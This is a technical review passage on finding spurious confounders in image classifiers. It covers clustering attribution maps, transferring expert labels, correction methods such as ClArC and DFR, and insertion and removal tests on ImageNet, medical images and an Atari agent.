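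Label transfer can save many hours of labelling. In *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers took an average of 4.9 seconds per image to label the confounder in photographs of birds. At that speed, one person would need about 276 hours to label the 202,599 portraits in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Judging 50 clusters at one minute each would take less than an hour. The advantage can disappear in small datasets. Labelling 1,000 images would take about 82 minutes, so an expert who already knows the confounder and can see it at a glance may not need clusters.

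### What the members must have in common

An auditor who copies an expert's verdict to a whole cluster assumes that its members are alike in whatever the expert judged. If the verdict fits only 90% of the members, the other 10% get a wrong label. The auditor can estimate the share of wrong labels by checking members at random. If 20 random members of a large cluster all fit the verdict, the auditor can be 95% confident that the verdict is wrong for no more than 14% of the cluster.

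Even in a tight cluster, a confounder label can be wrong for some images, because the label describes what an image contains and attributions reflect only what the model relied on. Suppose a horse photograph has a source tag, but the horse is so clear that the model gave the tag little relevance. Its attribution map will resemble those of untagged photographs, so it will be labelled "no tag". An auditor who wants to crop out every tag would miss this one, though the label would still be correct for counting how often the model relies on tags.

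Small groups are especially sensitive to clustering errors. Suppose a class has 490 ordinary images and ten exceptions. If the clustering puts 2% of the ordinary images in the exceptions' cluster, about half the images in that cluster are ordinary, even though 98% of the class is clustered correctly.

### Copying, spreading and training

Copying makes the cluster boundary decisive, since an image just inside it gets the full verdict and one just outside gets none. Label spreading instead passes judgements along the links of a neighbour graph. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, describe the rule, which updates the scores *F* of all the images repeatedly until they stop changing:

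*F*ₜ₊₁ = *αTF*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*Y*.

Here *Y* contains the expert's judgements, *T* averages the scores of each image's neighbours, and *α* sets how much the neighbours count relative to the original judgements.

In the earlier example of six horse maps, a single link between maps 3 and 4 joined two triangles. Suppose an expert finds that the model relied on the horse in map 1, which gets −1, and on the tag in map 6, which gets +1. The other maps start at 0. With *α* = 0.8, the scores for maps 1 to 6 settle at

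−0.30, −0.16, −0.10, 0.10, 0.16, 0.30.

The two judgements give all six maps a label. Maps 3 and 4, where the triangles meet, have the scores closest to zero. The expert has to supply judgements of both kinds, because a judgement for map 6 alone would give every map a positive score.

The auditor can also train a small classifier on the judged cases and use it to label the rest. The classifier labels images even if no chain of similar images connects them to a judged case. This is useful but risky, because the labels can hide the fact that nobody has judged any image in a group. Label spreading, by contrast, leaves the scores at 0 in any separate piece of the neighbour graph that contains no judged image, so the auditor can see that someone needs to look there.

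*SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, takes a similar approach. Its developers labelled 20 images for each value of the confounder label, built prototypes from them, and used these to estimate the remaining labels. The estimates had an area under the curve of 97.3% for chest X-rays and 95.4% for birds, but only 80.9% for skin lesions, where 50% is chance. When the developers deliberately added errors, those in the expert's labels lowered the final model's worst-group accuracy less than those in the estimated labels, probably because a few wrong examples shift a prototype only slightly.

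### Extending judgements about a few images

In SLIM, the expert judges single images instead of whole clusters. The method weights a network's internal features by their Grad-CAM attributions, so that images are close together if the model relied on similar content. K-means divides the images into clusters, and the expert judges whether the model focused on the right thing in the image nearest to each centre. Label spreading then estimates the answer for every other image. Xuan and colleagues discarded the images where the model had probably focused on the wrong thing, selected a balanced subset of the rest, and trained a new model on it.

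SLIM was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset with 4,795 training photographs in which 95% of water birds appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land. With 120 answers, SLIM raised the worst group accuracy (the lowest accuracy in any combination of bird and background) from 62.6% to 89.1%. With 60 answers it reached 78.2%, and using more than 120 brought hardly any improvement. Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups a model does badly on, reached 89.9% but needed the true group label of every training image. SLIM's results measure the spread labels only indirectly, because the new model also benefited from the balanced selection.

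The question the expert is asked also matters. Crowd workers agreed 94.6% of the time on whether the model had focused on the right part of a bird photograph, but only 81.9% of the time on the confounder label. For NICO, a dataset of objects in many settings, the figures were 95.1% and 70.1%. Judging the model's focus may therefore be a more reliable starting point than judging the image. However, Xuan and colleagues note that their method misses confounders such as colour and lighting, which are not confined to a particular region.

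AttributionScanner uses similar features but lets the expert label whole clusters. Label spreading then gives each unlabelled cluster a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to reflect a spurious cue. The expert can see and override these scores. For Waterbirds, experts marked six of 46 clusters as spurious.

To test the spread scores, Xuan and colleagues retrained the bird model with noise over the regions it had wrongly relied on, once for only the clusters that experts had marked and once for every cluster with a high score. They then subtracted the model's accuracy with noise over the bird from its accuracy with noise over the spurious regions. The difference should be positive if the model relies on the bird. It was 0.2 percentage points before retraining, 6.6 with the experts' marks and 9.5 with the spread scores. For a model that recognises grey hair, the differences were −0.4,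 1.1 and 2.1 points. The spread scores were evidently useful, but adding noise to more images could have strengthened the effect even if some of the scores were wrong.

The method also assumes that clusters based on valid cues are far from those based on spurious ones. This is plausible when the only cues are birds and backgrounds. But Xuan and colleagues point out that in ImageNet, clusters of huskies and king penguins may be far apart even though the model relies on valid features in both.

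Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, apply one judgement to many images without clustering. They used a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because the neurons in such networks tend to respond to features that people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction. For each neuron, five crowd workers looked at the five images that activated it most strongly and decided whether the feature was part of the object or spurious. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious. Singla and Feizi then applied each verdict to the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most strongly.

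They report that this generalised with an accuracy of 95%. To measure this, workers compared the five images with the highest activations among the 65 with the five that had the lowest, and said whether the heatmaps highlighted the same feature. The majority said yes for 152 of the 160 spurious features, so the 95% is a share of features, not of correctly labelled images. This is good evidence that the feature is still recognisable at the bottom of the list, though nobody checked the 55 images in between. The method also does not cover the roughly 1,235 other images in the class, some of which may contain the same feature.

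### A test against known labels

The study by Delzer and Bender measures label transfer directly, because they knew the true confounder label of every image. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | What the model should recognise | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
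| Camelyon17 | Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast of the hospital |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size |

The researchers cut every dataset except the follicle one to 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, both classes have 490 ordinary images and ten exceptions. In the asymmetric version, one class has that same split, and the other is divided evenly between the two values of the confounder. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images, and they kept its natural, less extreme imbalance.

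They clustered the attributions with SpRAy, outlined most groups by hand, and gave every member of a group the same confounder label. The table shows the results for the minority groups in the cut datasets. Each of these minority groups actually has ten members.

| Minority group | Images given the label | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: dark squares | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric: bright squares | 11 | 9 |
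| Squares, asymmetric: bright squares | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric: not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric: smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric: cancerous | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric: cancerous | 11 | 9 |

The labels were almost perfect for Squares, where the confounder is simple and covers most of the image. For the follicles, 63% to 97% of the labels in each group were correct. The table has no rows for the hair colour data, the asymmetric watermark data or the healthy tissue in the symmetric breast cancer data, because the researchers found no usable groups in them.

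The worst result comes from the portraits of people who are not smiling. Ten of these 500 images have a bold watermark, and the rest have a pale one. The researchers labelled 30 images as bold, but 24 of those had pale watermarks, and they labelled four of the ten bold ones as pale. They labelled 472 of the 500 images correctly, or 94.4%, whereas labelling every image as pale would have scored 98%.

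The group was still useful. It had six bold watermarks, compared with an average of 0.6 in 30 random images. At the crowd workers' speed, someone could check all 30 images in about two and a half minutes and remove the 24 errors. Finding the four missing images would mean searching the other 470, which would take 38 minutes. An auditor who plans to check the minority groups by hand should therefore include doubtful images in them. Some of the 24 errors may also have had an opacity close to 50%, where the true label changes.

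Extreme imbalance makes the task harder, but it can't explain all the errors. In the asymmetric breast cancer data, the healthy images come equally from the two hospitals, yet only 71% and 65% of the labels in the two groups were correct, while random labelling would be correct 50% of the time.

### Correcting a model with transferred labels

Wrong labels matter most if someone uses them to correct the model. Delzer and Bender ran four correction methods twice, once with the true labels and once with the transferred ones. Two of the methods start from a direction *v* in the network's activations that represents the confounder. One way to find *v* is to take images of a single class and subtract the mean activations of those without the confounder from the mean activations of those with it. Using a single class prevents *v* from also representing the difference between classes.

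P-ClArC, or projective class artifact compensation, adds a step to the network that gives every image the same amount of the confounder. If *v* has length 1 and *z* is the mean activation of the images without the confounder, the new activation is

*a*′ = *a* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*a* − *v*ᵀ*z*).

For example, if the component along *v* is 6 for a portrait with a bold watermark and 1 on average for portraits without one, the projection sets it to 1 in both cases. The later layers can no longer use it to tell the images apart, and a short round of further training helps them adapt. However, the projection also removes any valid information along *v*.

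RR-ClArC, where RR stands for "right reason", leaves the activations in place and retrains the model with a penalty. The new training objective is

*L* = *L*₀ + *λ*(*g* · *v*)²,

where *L*₀ is the ordinary classification loss, *g* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if a small step along *v* would change the output, so the model learns to ignore the confounder.

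The other two methods use the group labels directly. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group, and Group DRO is the method already compared with SLIM. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average group accuracy on test images (the mean of the four groups' accuracies), first for true labels and then for transferred ones.

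| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
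| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |

Across the 20 pairs, the corrections raised accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points with true labels and 7.8 with transferred ones, so transferred labels preserved about three quarters of the benefit. This estimate is favourable because the table leaves out the four datasets for which the researchers could not obtain a full set of usable labels.

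The average also hides considerable harm to the groups the model serves worst. In the asymmetric breast cancer data, the uncorrected model had a worst-group accuracy of 42.1%. With true labels, all four methods raised it, to between 54.9% and 75.6%. With transferred labels, only DFR raised it, and the other three methods lowered it to between 32.2% and 38.6%.

P-ClArC was fairly robust to poor labels, improving average group accuracy on all five datasets. The way it finds its direction may help explain this. In the watermark example, only 20% of the supposedly bold portraits were bold, compared with about 1% of the supposedly pale ones. If the errors were random, the difference between the two means would shrink to about a fifth of its true size but keep the same direction. Rescaling *v* to length 1 would then undo the shrinkage, although random variation between images would have more influence.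 But errors from clustering are seldom random. If the 24 false members shared a dark background, for instance, the direction would partly represent dark backgrounds, so the projection would remove the wrong information.

A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters images until the model changes its prediction, and a teacher then decides whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. With four altered versions of each image, an expert would have to judge up to 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000, which is far more work than labelling the originals.

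### Why some results improved with worse labels

In five of the 20 pairs, the transferred labels gave a better result than the true ones. In the most striking case, RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares reached 86.8% with the transferred labels and 79.6% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to how they chose the final models.

For each method, the researchers kept the settings that gave the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. In the cut datasets, each minority group has only two validation images. Getting one of them right adds 50 points to its group's accuracy and 12.5 points to the average of the four groups. An image from a majority group of 98 adds about a quarter of a point to that average, so one minority image counts as much as 49 majority images.

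This makes it easy to choose a poor model by chance. A model that classifies 30% of a minority group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. The search for P-ClArC covered 156 combinations of 13 positions in the network, two classes, two ways of computing the direction and three ways of summarising the activations. If all of them were this poor and their results were independent, about 14 would classify both images correctly.

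The three best versions of RR-ClArC with true labels on symmetric Squares had identical validation scores, so the researchers averaged their test results. With transferred labels, the version with the highest validation score happened to be the best on the test images. Chance in choosing a version also affected the P-ClArC results on the follicle data. With true labels, the chosen version scored 76.6%, but the same settings with a different way of computing the direction would have scored 81.1%, more than the 78.3% with transferred labels.

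Mistakes in the validation labels make the choice of model even less reliable. On the watermark data, one of the 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC models trained with transferred labels did almost as well on the test images as the best model with true labels. The researchers would not have chosen it, because it ranked only twelfth on the validation images. The poor training labels were therefore good enough to produce an effective correction that was missed because of the poor validation labels. If an auditor can check only a few labels by hand, the minority groups in the validation set are a good place to start.

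The true and transferred labels are almost the same on Squares, so the differences there give a rough idea of how much of the variation is due to chance. They range from 9.0 points worse to 7.2 points better, with an average loss of 1.1 points. On the other three datasets, the average loss is about 4 points. Poor labels probably do make results worse, but only two losses, both for RR-ClArC, are larger than the 9.0-point loss on Squares. Repeating the experiment with several random selections of images would give a much better estimate.

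### When the expert's own boundary is uncertain

Delzer and Bender could check their labels against a known watermark or hospital. Many audits have no such answer to check against, and two experts may judge the same case differently. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *DECODE*, using features inside a language model. A separate program had split the model's activations into 16,384 features, and other language models had written explanations of what each feature responds to. Three experts decided whether the explanations were accurate and, if not, what had gone wrong.

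Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to all the features. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, then created reference labels by re-examining the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category. Kim and colleagues scored the labels against this reference from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to five categories. The experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the extended labels scored only between 0.23 and 0.29. The test was harder than average for the classifier because the system had deliberately selected many ambiguous features for the experts to judge. The reference labels also reflect one person's reading, not an independent ground truth.

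The experts' totals differed most for rare categories. One category was for explanations that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending. The first expert put three features in it, and the classifier extended this to 70. For the other two experts, six judgements became 1,187 and four became 820. The totals for features with no coherent pattern were much closer, at 7,123, 7,369 and 7,613. Kim and colleagues explain that each expert decided where a category ends only once and in isolation, and the classifier then applied that decision to thousands of cases. They suggest a shared codebook with reference examples for every category, and sending borderline cases to more than one expert. These measures could also help with image clusters, for instance if the codebook specified in advance how faint a watermark can be before it counts as absent.

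Combining the three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's full set of labels. Most of this gain came from replacing extended labels with manual ones. Between them, the experts had judged all 233 test features by hand, so the combined score does not show that the classifier's labels for the other features improved.

The study also found signs of anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first suggestion one sees. One expert read a summary of the machine-written explanations before looking at the examples. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. This expert reversed three judgements this way. The other two looked at the examples first and showed no such pattern. Results from three people are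 weak evidence, but looking at the examples first takes little effort. Someone reviewing image clusters can look at the photographs and heatmaps before reading a generated description or a score that label spreading has already assigned.

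## Testing whether the suspected feature drives the predictions

An expert's verdict on a cluster is a hypothesis about the model. If the verdict is "source tag", the auditor knows that the photographs in the cluster have similar attribution maps, with a lot of relevance on the tag. This does not prove that the predictions would change without the tag, because different LRP rules give the same tag different shares of the score. The photographs may also share a second feature that nobody noticed. To test the hypothesis, the auditor has to change only the tag and compare the model's predictions before and after.

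The auditor can insert the feature into images that lack it or remove it from images that have it. Insertion tests whether the feature is enough to push other images towards the class. Removal tests whether the predictions for affected images need the feature. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model answers "horse" when its evidence adds up to at least 5 points, and the feature contributes 3. Inserting the feature into a car photograph with no other evidence for a horse won't produce the answer "horse", but removing it from a horse photograph that scores 6 will change the answer.

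| Points for the horse | Points for the tag | Tag added to a car photograph | Tag removed from a horse photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 points, "horse" | 6 points, still "horse" |
| 3 | 3 | 3 points, not "horse" | 3 points, no longer "horse" |
| 1 | 6 | 6 points, "horse" | 1 point, no longer "horse" |
| 6 | 1 | 1 point, not "horse" | 6 points, still "horse" |

An auditor has to both remove and insert tags to find both models' errors. Removing tags alone would miss that the model that gives 6 points to each feature mistakes a tagged car for a horse. The model that gives 3 points to each fails on every horse without a tag, which inserting tags alone would miss.

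Predicted classes and probabilities can also hide an effect. Suppose the score for "horse" exceeds that of the only other class by 8, giving "horse" a probability of 99.97%. If the tag accounts for half of this difference, removing it lowers the probability only to 98.2%. The auditor should therefore compare the raw scores as well.

### Measuring the change

Anders and colleagues define the model's sensitivity to a feature as an average change in its output. If *h* is a function that adds the feature to an image, the result for insertion is

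*S* = (1/*n*) Σₓ ‖*f*(*h*(*x*)) − *f*(*x*)‖,

where *x* runs over *n* images without the feature. For removal, *h* takes the feature away and *x* runs over images that have it.

This measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a patch that merely disrupts the network also gets a high value. An auditor who suspects a horse tag needs to see the score for "horse" rise, since a drop in the score for "car" could have many causes. In the same study's test with coloured digits, the researchers gave every test digit the colour they had planted in one class, and most networks that had learned the colour tended to predict that class. For one network, trained with the colour on the digit 2, accuracy also fell but the wrong answers did not concentrate on 2, so the colour probably disrupted its predictions without serving as a sign of a 2.

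Insertion is usually easier than removal. To add a watermark, the auditor copies its pixels onto an image:

*h*(*x*) = (1 − *α*)*x* + *αz*,

where *z* contains the watermark's colours and *α* its opacity, which is zero wherever the watermark does not reach. Removing it requires the pixels underneath, and an opaque watermark has destroyed them. The auditor has to fill the gap with a guess, and the network may react to the filling. Removal is also possible only on images that contain the feature, and for a rare feature there may be very few. If an auditor has only ten such images and all of them react to the removal, the auditor can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of such images would.

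Either edit can change a prediction by damaging the image, so a useful control is to paste a neutral patch of the same size in the same place.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane padding

SpRAy found four clusters among the PASCAL VOC horse photographs, two of which had formed around the source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's output. They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly recognised as a car, and its prediction changed to "horse".

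Damage to the photograph probably doesn't explain the weaker decision, because the same cut barely changed the neural network's output. The Ferrari photograph shows that the tag can affect a prediction more than a whole car does. To estimate how often this happens, an auditor would have to paste the tag onto many more photographs.

The same classifier recognises boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. A photograph of a shipwreck on land served as a test without the water. The Fisher vector classifier treated the picture as strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane", while the neural network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. This test is weaker than one with an edited photograph, because a wreck may differ from other boats in more ways than the missing water.

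The neural network also had a flaw, which the researchers had missed when they read its heatmaps by hand. For aeroplanes, the eigenvalues of its attribution maps had large gaps, which suggested several distinct strategies. In one of them, the relevance was on the padding at the image borders.

The padding was added when the photographs were prepared for the network, which accepts only square images. The software shrank each photograph until its longer side had 256 pixels, then filled the rest of the square by repeating the outermost pixels. A photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3 becomes 256 by 192 pixels, so a quarter of the square is padding. Training used crops of 227 by 227 pixels, and each crop of such a photograph still contains at least 35 rows of padding. The outermost pixels of an aeroplane photograph usually show sky, so the padding becomes a smooth blue stripe. Relevance on this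 stripe looks much like relevance on the sky, which may also explain why the reviewers missed the padding.

Changing the method of padding strongly affected the network's output. This test isolates the effect of the padding unusually well because the padding is not part of the photograph, so the researchers could replace it without altering the aeroplane or guessing at hidden pixels. The result also means that someone who used the network with different padding software would get different predictions for the same photographs.

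### Jigsaw patterns, corners and borders in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues used the separability ranking to find several suspicious classes in ImageNet. Many pictures in the "jigsaw puzzle" class are ordinary photographs overlaid with the same pattern of puzzle lines. The researchers trained a network further on 100 ImageNet classes, and its accuracy collapsed when they added the pattern to every validation image.

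The researchers think accuracy fell because the pattern is such a clear sign of the class. The fall does not prove this, since lines across a picture could also confuse the network. Counting how many of the wrong answers were "jigsaw puzzle" would help distinguish the two explanations. Inserting the pattern also cannot show whether the predictions for real jigsaw pictures depend on it.

Even if the pattern does lead the network to predict "jigsaw puzzle", this may not be an error. A picture of a panda covered in puzzle lines is arguably a picture of a jigsaw puzzle, and for many images in the class the lines are the only sign of one. One could reasonably object that a single fixed pattern, copied onto any image, should not be enough to produce that prediction. Tests can establish what the model relies on, but an expert has to decide whether it should.

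In the same insertion test, a Chinese watermark across the centre of carton photographs clearly lowered accuracy, but a small Alibaba watermark at the bottom right had only a weak effect. The Alibaba watermark appears in many classes, so it is a poor sign of any one of them, and cropping during training may often have cut it off.

Adding the rounded corners from photographs of stoles hardly changed the model's predictions. Anders and colleagues presume that this is because the corners are small and appear in only a few images in the class. But they also note that the images with rounded corners always show the same person in the same blue stole, which suggests another explanation. Although the cluster was real, the expert could easily have named the wrong shared feature.

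To test the grey border around photographs of mountain bikes, the researchers computed a direction meant to represent the border, as in the concept method described earlier. They added this direction at three depths of the network instead of pasting pixels into the images. The network then did much worse than one they had retrained to ignore the direction, so the direction affects its predictions. Heatmaps suggest that the direction does represent the border, because they show less relevance in exactly that area for the retrained network.

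### Retraining against the garbage truck watermark

Another test is to train a model to stop using the suspected feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) adds the feature to training images of other classes and continues training. The feature then no longer indicates a particular class, so the network has to rely on other features. If the original network relied on the suspected feature, the retrained one should classify images much more accurately when the feature appears in all of them.

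On the coloured digits, the correction brought every network close to its usual accuracy, even when all the test images were coloured.

For ImageNet's garbage trucks, the suspected feature was a watermark in the bottom left corner. Anders and colleagues trained a corrected network for ten more passes through the data, adding the watermark to training images. Because additional training alone can change accuracy, they also trained a comparison network for ten passes without adding the watermark. Putting the watermark on every validation image affected both networks only slightly, and the corrected network did at best marginally better. The researchers call this somewhat surprising, since the watermark had formed a clearly separate cluster. The corrected network's heatmaps did consistently assign less relevance to the watermark. The watermark therefore probably contributed to the score for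 "garbage truck", but rarely by enough to determine the prediction.

The comparison network failed on images with the jigsaw pattern, while the corrected network got about half of them right. The correction also helped clearly with the Chinese watermark on cartons and slightly with the mannequin heads in photographs of stoles.

Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor measure of whether a correction worked. A confounder helps the model on these images, so a successful correction should lower accuracy slightly, but so would one that merely damages the network. On the coloured digits, the confounder raised accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. The auditor needs test images in which the feature is no longer correlated with the class.

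### Skin lesions and features that vary in shape

Unlike a watermark, a mannequin head or a plaster looks different in every photograph. For such features, Anders and colleagues changed the network's internal activations instead of the image. They computed a direction that represents the feature, as they had for the mountain bike border, and added it to the activations for other images.

They used this method on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Colourful plasters appear in only one class, melanocytic nevus, a harmless type of mole. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. The researchers trained a network that classified 82% of held-out images correctly, then added the plaster direction at three different depths. The table shows the average probabilities.

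| Where they added the direction | True class | Melanocytic nevus |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Input | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Layer 4 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Layer 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

About half the images show nevi, which explains the 0.51 in the first row. The averages for the true class probably exclude these images, because otherwise those averages could not fall so low while the probability of a nevus rises to 0.94.

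At the input, the change lowered both probabilities, so it only disrupted the network's predictions. At layers 4 and 10, the change shifted the predictions strongly towards the harmless class. The direction therefore represents something the network uses as evidence for a nevus.

If the direction doesn't capture the plaster well, something else may be affecting the predictions. Heatmaps for three example images suggest that it captures the plaster well at layer 10, where the relevance for the direction was on the plasters. At layer 4, some of the relevance was on the mole itself. The size of the change to the activations may also matter. In the ImageNet experiments, the researchers mixed the original activations and the direction in equal parts, which is probably a much larger change than a small object in a photograph would cause.

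The researchers also reversed the effect by using P-ClArC to project the direction out of the activations, which returned the probabilities at layer 10 to 0.96 and 0.52. But this removes the same direction they had just added, so the reversal would work even if the direction had nothing to do with plasters. Pasting real plasters onto photographs of melanomas would be a more convincing test, and fairly easy, since a plaster can sit beside a lesion without covering any of it.

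A direction can capture more than the intended feature, as an experiment with faces shows. In Adience, a collection of face photographs, shirt collars are common on men and rare on women. Anders and colleagues hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars and computed a direction from them. Adding it at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. Projecting it out again lowered the probability to 0.40, well below the original 0.51.

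The direction had apparently captured more than collars, since the heatmaps also showed some relevance on uncovered ears, which often appear in the same photographs. In photographs of women with collars, the projection did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance, and in one example increased it. Collars, ears or both may therefore have made the network predict "male", and an auditor could not tell which from the rise to 0.94 alone.

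### Planted and natural confounders in medical data

Pahde and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by planting features in four medical datasets. The datasets contained 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, 10,662 images of the digestive tract, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 heart recordings. In each dataset, they added a feature to some examples of one class and trained a network. They then added the feature to every test example. The false positive rate is the share of examples from other classes that the network wrongly assigned to the affected class. The arrows in the table show how results changed when they added the feature to the test data.

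| Affected class | Planted feature | Share of the class with it | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Black microscope circle | 20% | 87% → 28% | 2% → 85% |
| Disease of the digestive tract | Timestamp | 10% | 97% → 60% | 2% → 48% |
| Enlarged heart, on X-rays | Increased brightness | 10% | 81% → 42% | 9% → 73% |
| Thickened heart muscle, in recordings | Constant signal in one lead | 50% | 96% → 94% | 0% → 43% |

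The image results are for a ResNet50 network. Two other types of network relied on the planted features at least as much in most cases. The most extreme result came from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With increased brightness, it predicted an enlarged heart in 97% of the patients who did not have one.

The insertion results are strong, and the false positive rates show that the errors went in the expected direction. A feature present in only a tenth of one class was enough to cause these errors.

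The heart recordings show why an auditor should not rely on overall accuracy. It fell by only two percentage points, although the network now wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart muscle in 43% of the unaffected recordings. The dataset has 23 conditions, so a 43-point increase in errors for one of them changes the average across them by about 1.9 points.

Clustering and related methods also revealed features that nobody had planted. In the skin-lesion data, these included rulers and a bluish tint for melanoma, plasters and reddish skin for melanocytic nevus, and light reflections and pen marks for benign keratosis, a harmless growth. Insertion tubes were associated with the absence of disease in the digestive tract data, and pacemakers with an enlarged heart in the X-rays.

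The evidence for these natural confounders is less direct. Pahde and colleagues measured how well a direction in the network's activations separated images with the feature from images without it. In the best layer, the area under the curve was 0.98 for pacemakers and, after rounding, 1.00 for rulers and plasters. This shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but the network may not use that information in its predictions. The relevance clusters are better evidence that it does, because relevance depends on the class score.

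The researchers suggest locating a feature with a heatmap, cutting it out and pasting it onto other images. This would be a proper insertion test, but only if the heatmap covers the whole feature. For the planted microscope circle, the heatmaps marked mainly the inner edge of the black area. Their overlap with the true area (the shared area divided by the combined area) was at most 0.16. A copy cut out using such a heatmap would be a thin ring.

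An insertion test with rulers should also record more than one class score, because the network used the same channels for rulers when it predicted melanoma and benign keratosis. Adding a ruler might therefore push the prediction towards a dangerous diagnosis or a harmless one, depending on the rest of the image.

### Why relevance and sensitivity scores cannot replace the tests

Computing a score from the model takes less work than editing images, but such scores can be quite misleading. One is the share of relevance that falls on the suspected feature, and another is the sensitivity of the class score to a small step along the feature's direction. Evidence that they can mislead comes from Pahde and colleagues, who computed both scores and the accuracy on images with the planted feature before and after correcting their models.

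RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity along the direction. For the vision transformer trained on skin lesions, it reduced that sensitivity from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the black circle rose only from 27% to 31%, compared with 81% on clean images. In the digestive tract data, the sensitivity fell from 0.45 to 0.00 and the accuracy stayed at 42%. Despite the zero sensitivity, the networks probably still used the planted features in ways that a small step along one direction does not capture.

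The scores can also fail to reflect a correction that works. In the heart recordings, P-ClArC reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 2%, but the sensitivity measure rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. For these recordings, it measures the distance from a neutral value, so zero would mean no reliance on the feature. Another correction method, which penalises the gradient in the part of the recording with the planted signal, lowered the false positive rate to 32%, but the share of relevance in that part rose from 48% to 57%.

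The RR-ClArC correction did work on images. In the insertion test, it raised the ResNet50 network's accuracy on lesions with the circle from 28% to 76% and kept its accuracy on clean images at 86%. This also supports the original hypothesis, because making the network less dependent on the circle restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Movement data and computer games

Attributions can also be clustered for data other than images. Pahde and colleagues cite *Explaining Machine Learning Models for Clinical Gait Analysis* (2021) as an example of using this method to find typical and atypical model behaviour. Insertion and removal work well on recordings of movement or heartbeats, because a researcher can replace one stretch of one signal and leave the rest unchanged.

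When a model plays a game, researchers can test an explanation by watching what the model does next. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Atari's *Video Pinball* better than people. Its heatmaps showed relevance on the ball and the scoring switches but none on the flippers, which suggested that it did not use them. Its play confirmed this. The network nudged the virtual table so that the ball passed one switch four times, which earned an extra ball. It then steered the ball to another switch and scored there indefinitely, always nudging gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting the table.

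This supports the hypothesis about the flippers, but the researchers' further claim that the strategy would fail elsewhere needs a separate test. They expect the network to do well only until someone updates the game to prevent excessive nudging. The corresponding removal test would lower the tilt threshold and let the network play again.

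## Errors that attributions do not reveal

Clustering uses only the numbers that an attribution method supplies. If the method gives a confounder no relevance, the maps do not distinguish the affected images from the rest. The method may also highlight a feature that the model ignores, and a cluster can then form around that harmless feature. Researchers have found both failures, but mostly by studying maps one at a time, so the effect on clusters has to be inferred.

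### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network labelled backgrounds that contained no animal with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers computed maps with 15 attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, and compared them with an ideal map with all its relevance on the background. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods, including both LRP versions (0.65 and 0.69), scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A second ideal map, weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, gave scores from 0.78 to 0.98. That comparison is more lenient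 because it mainly tests whether adding the animal changes the map.

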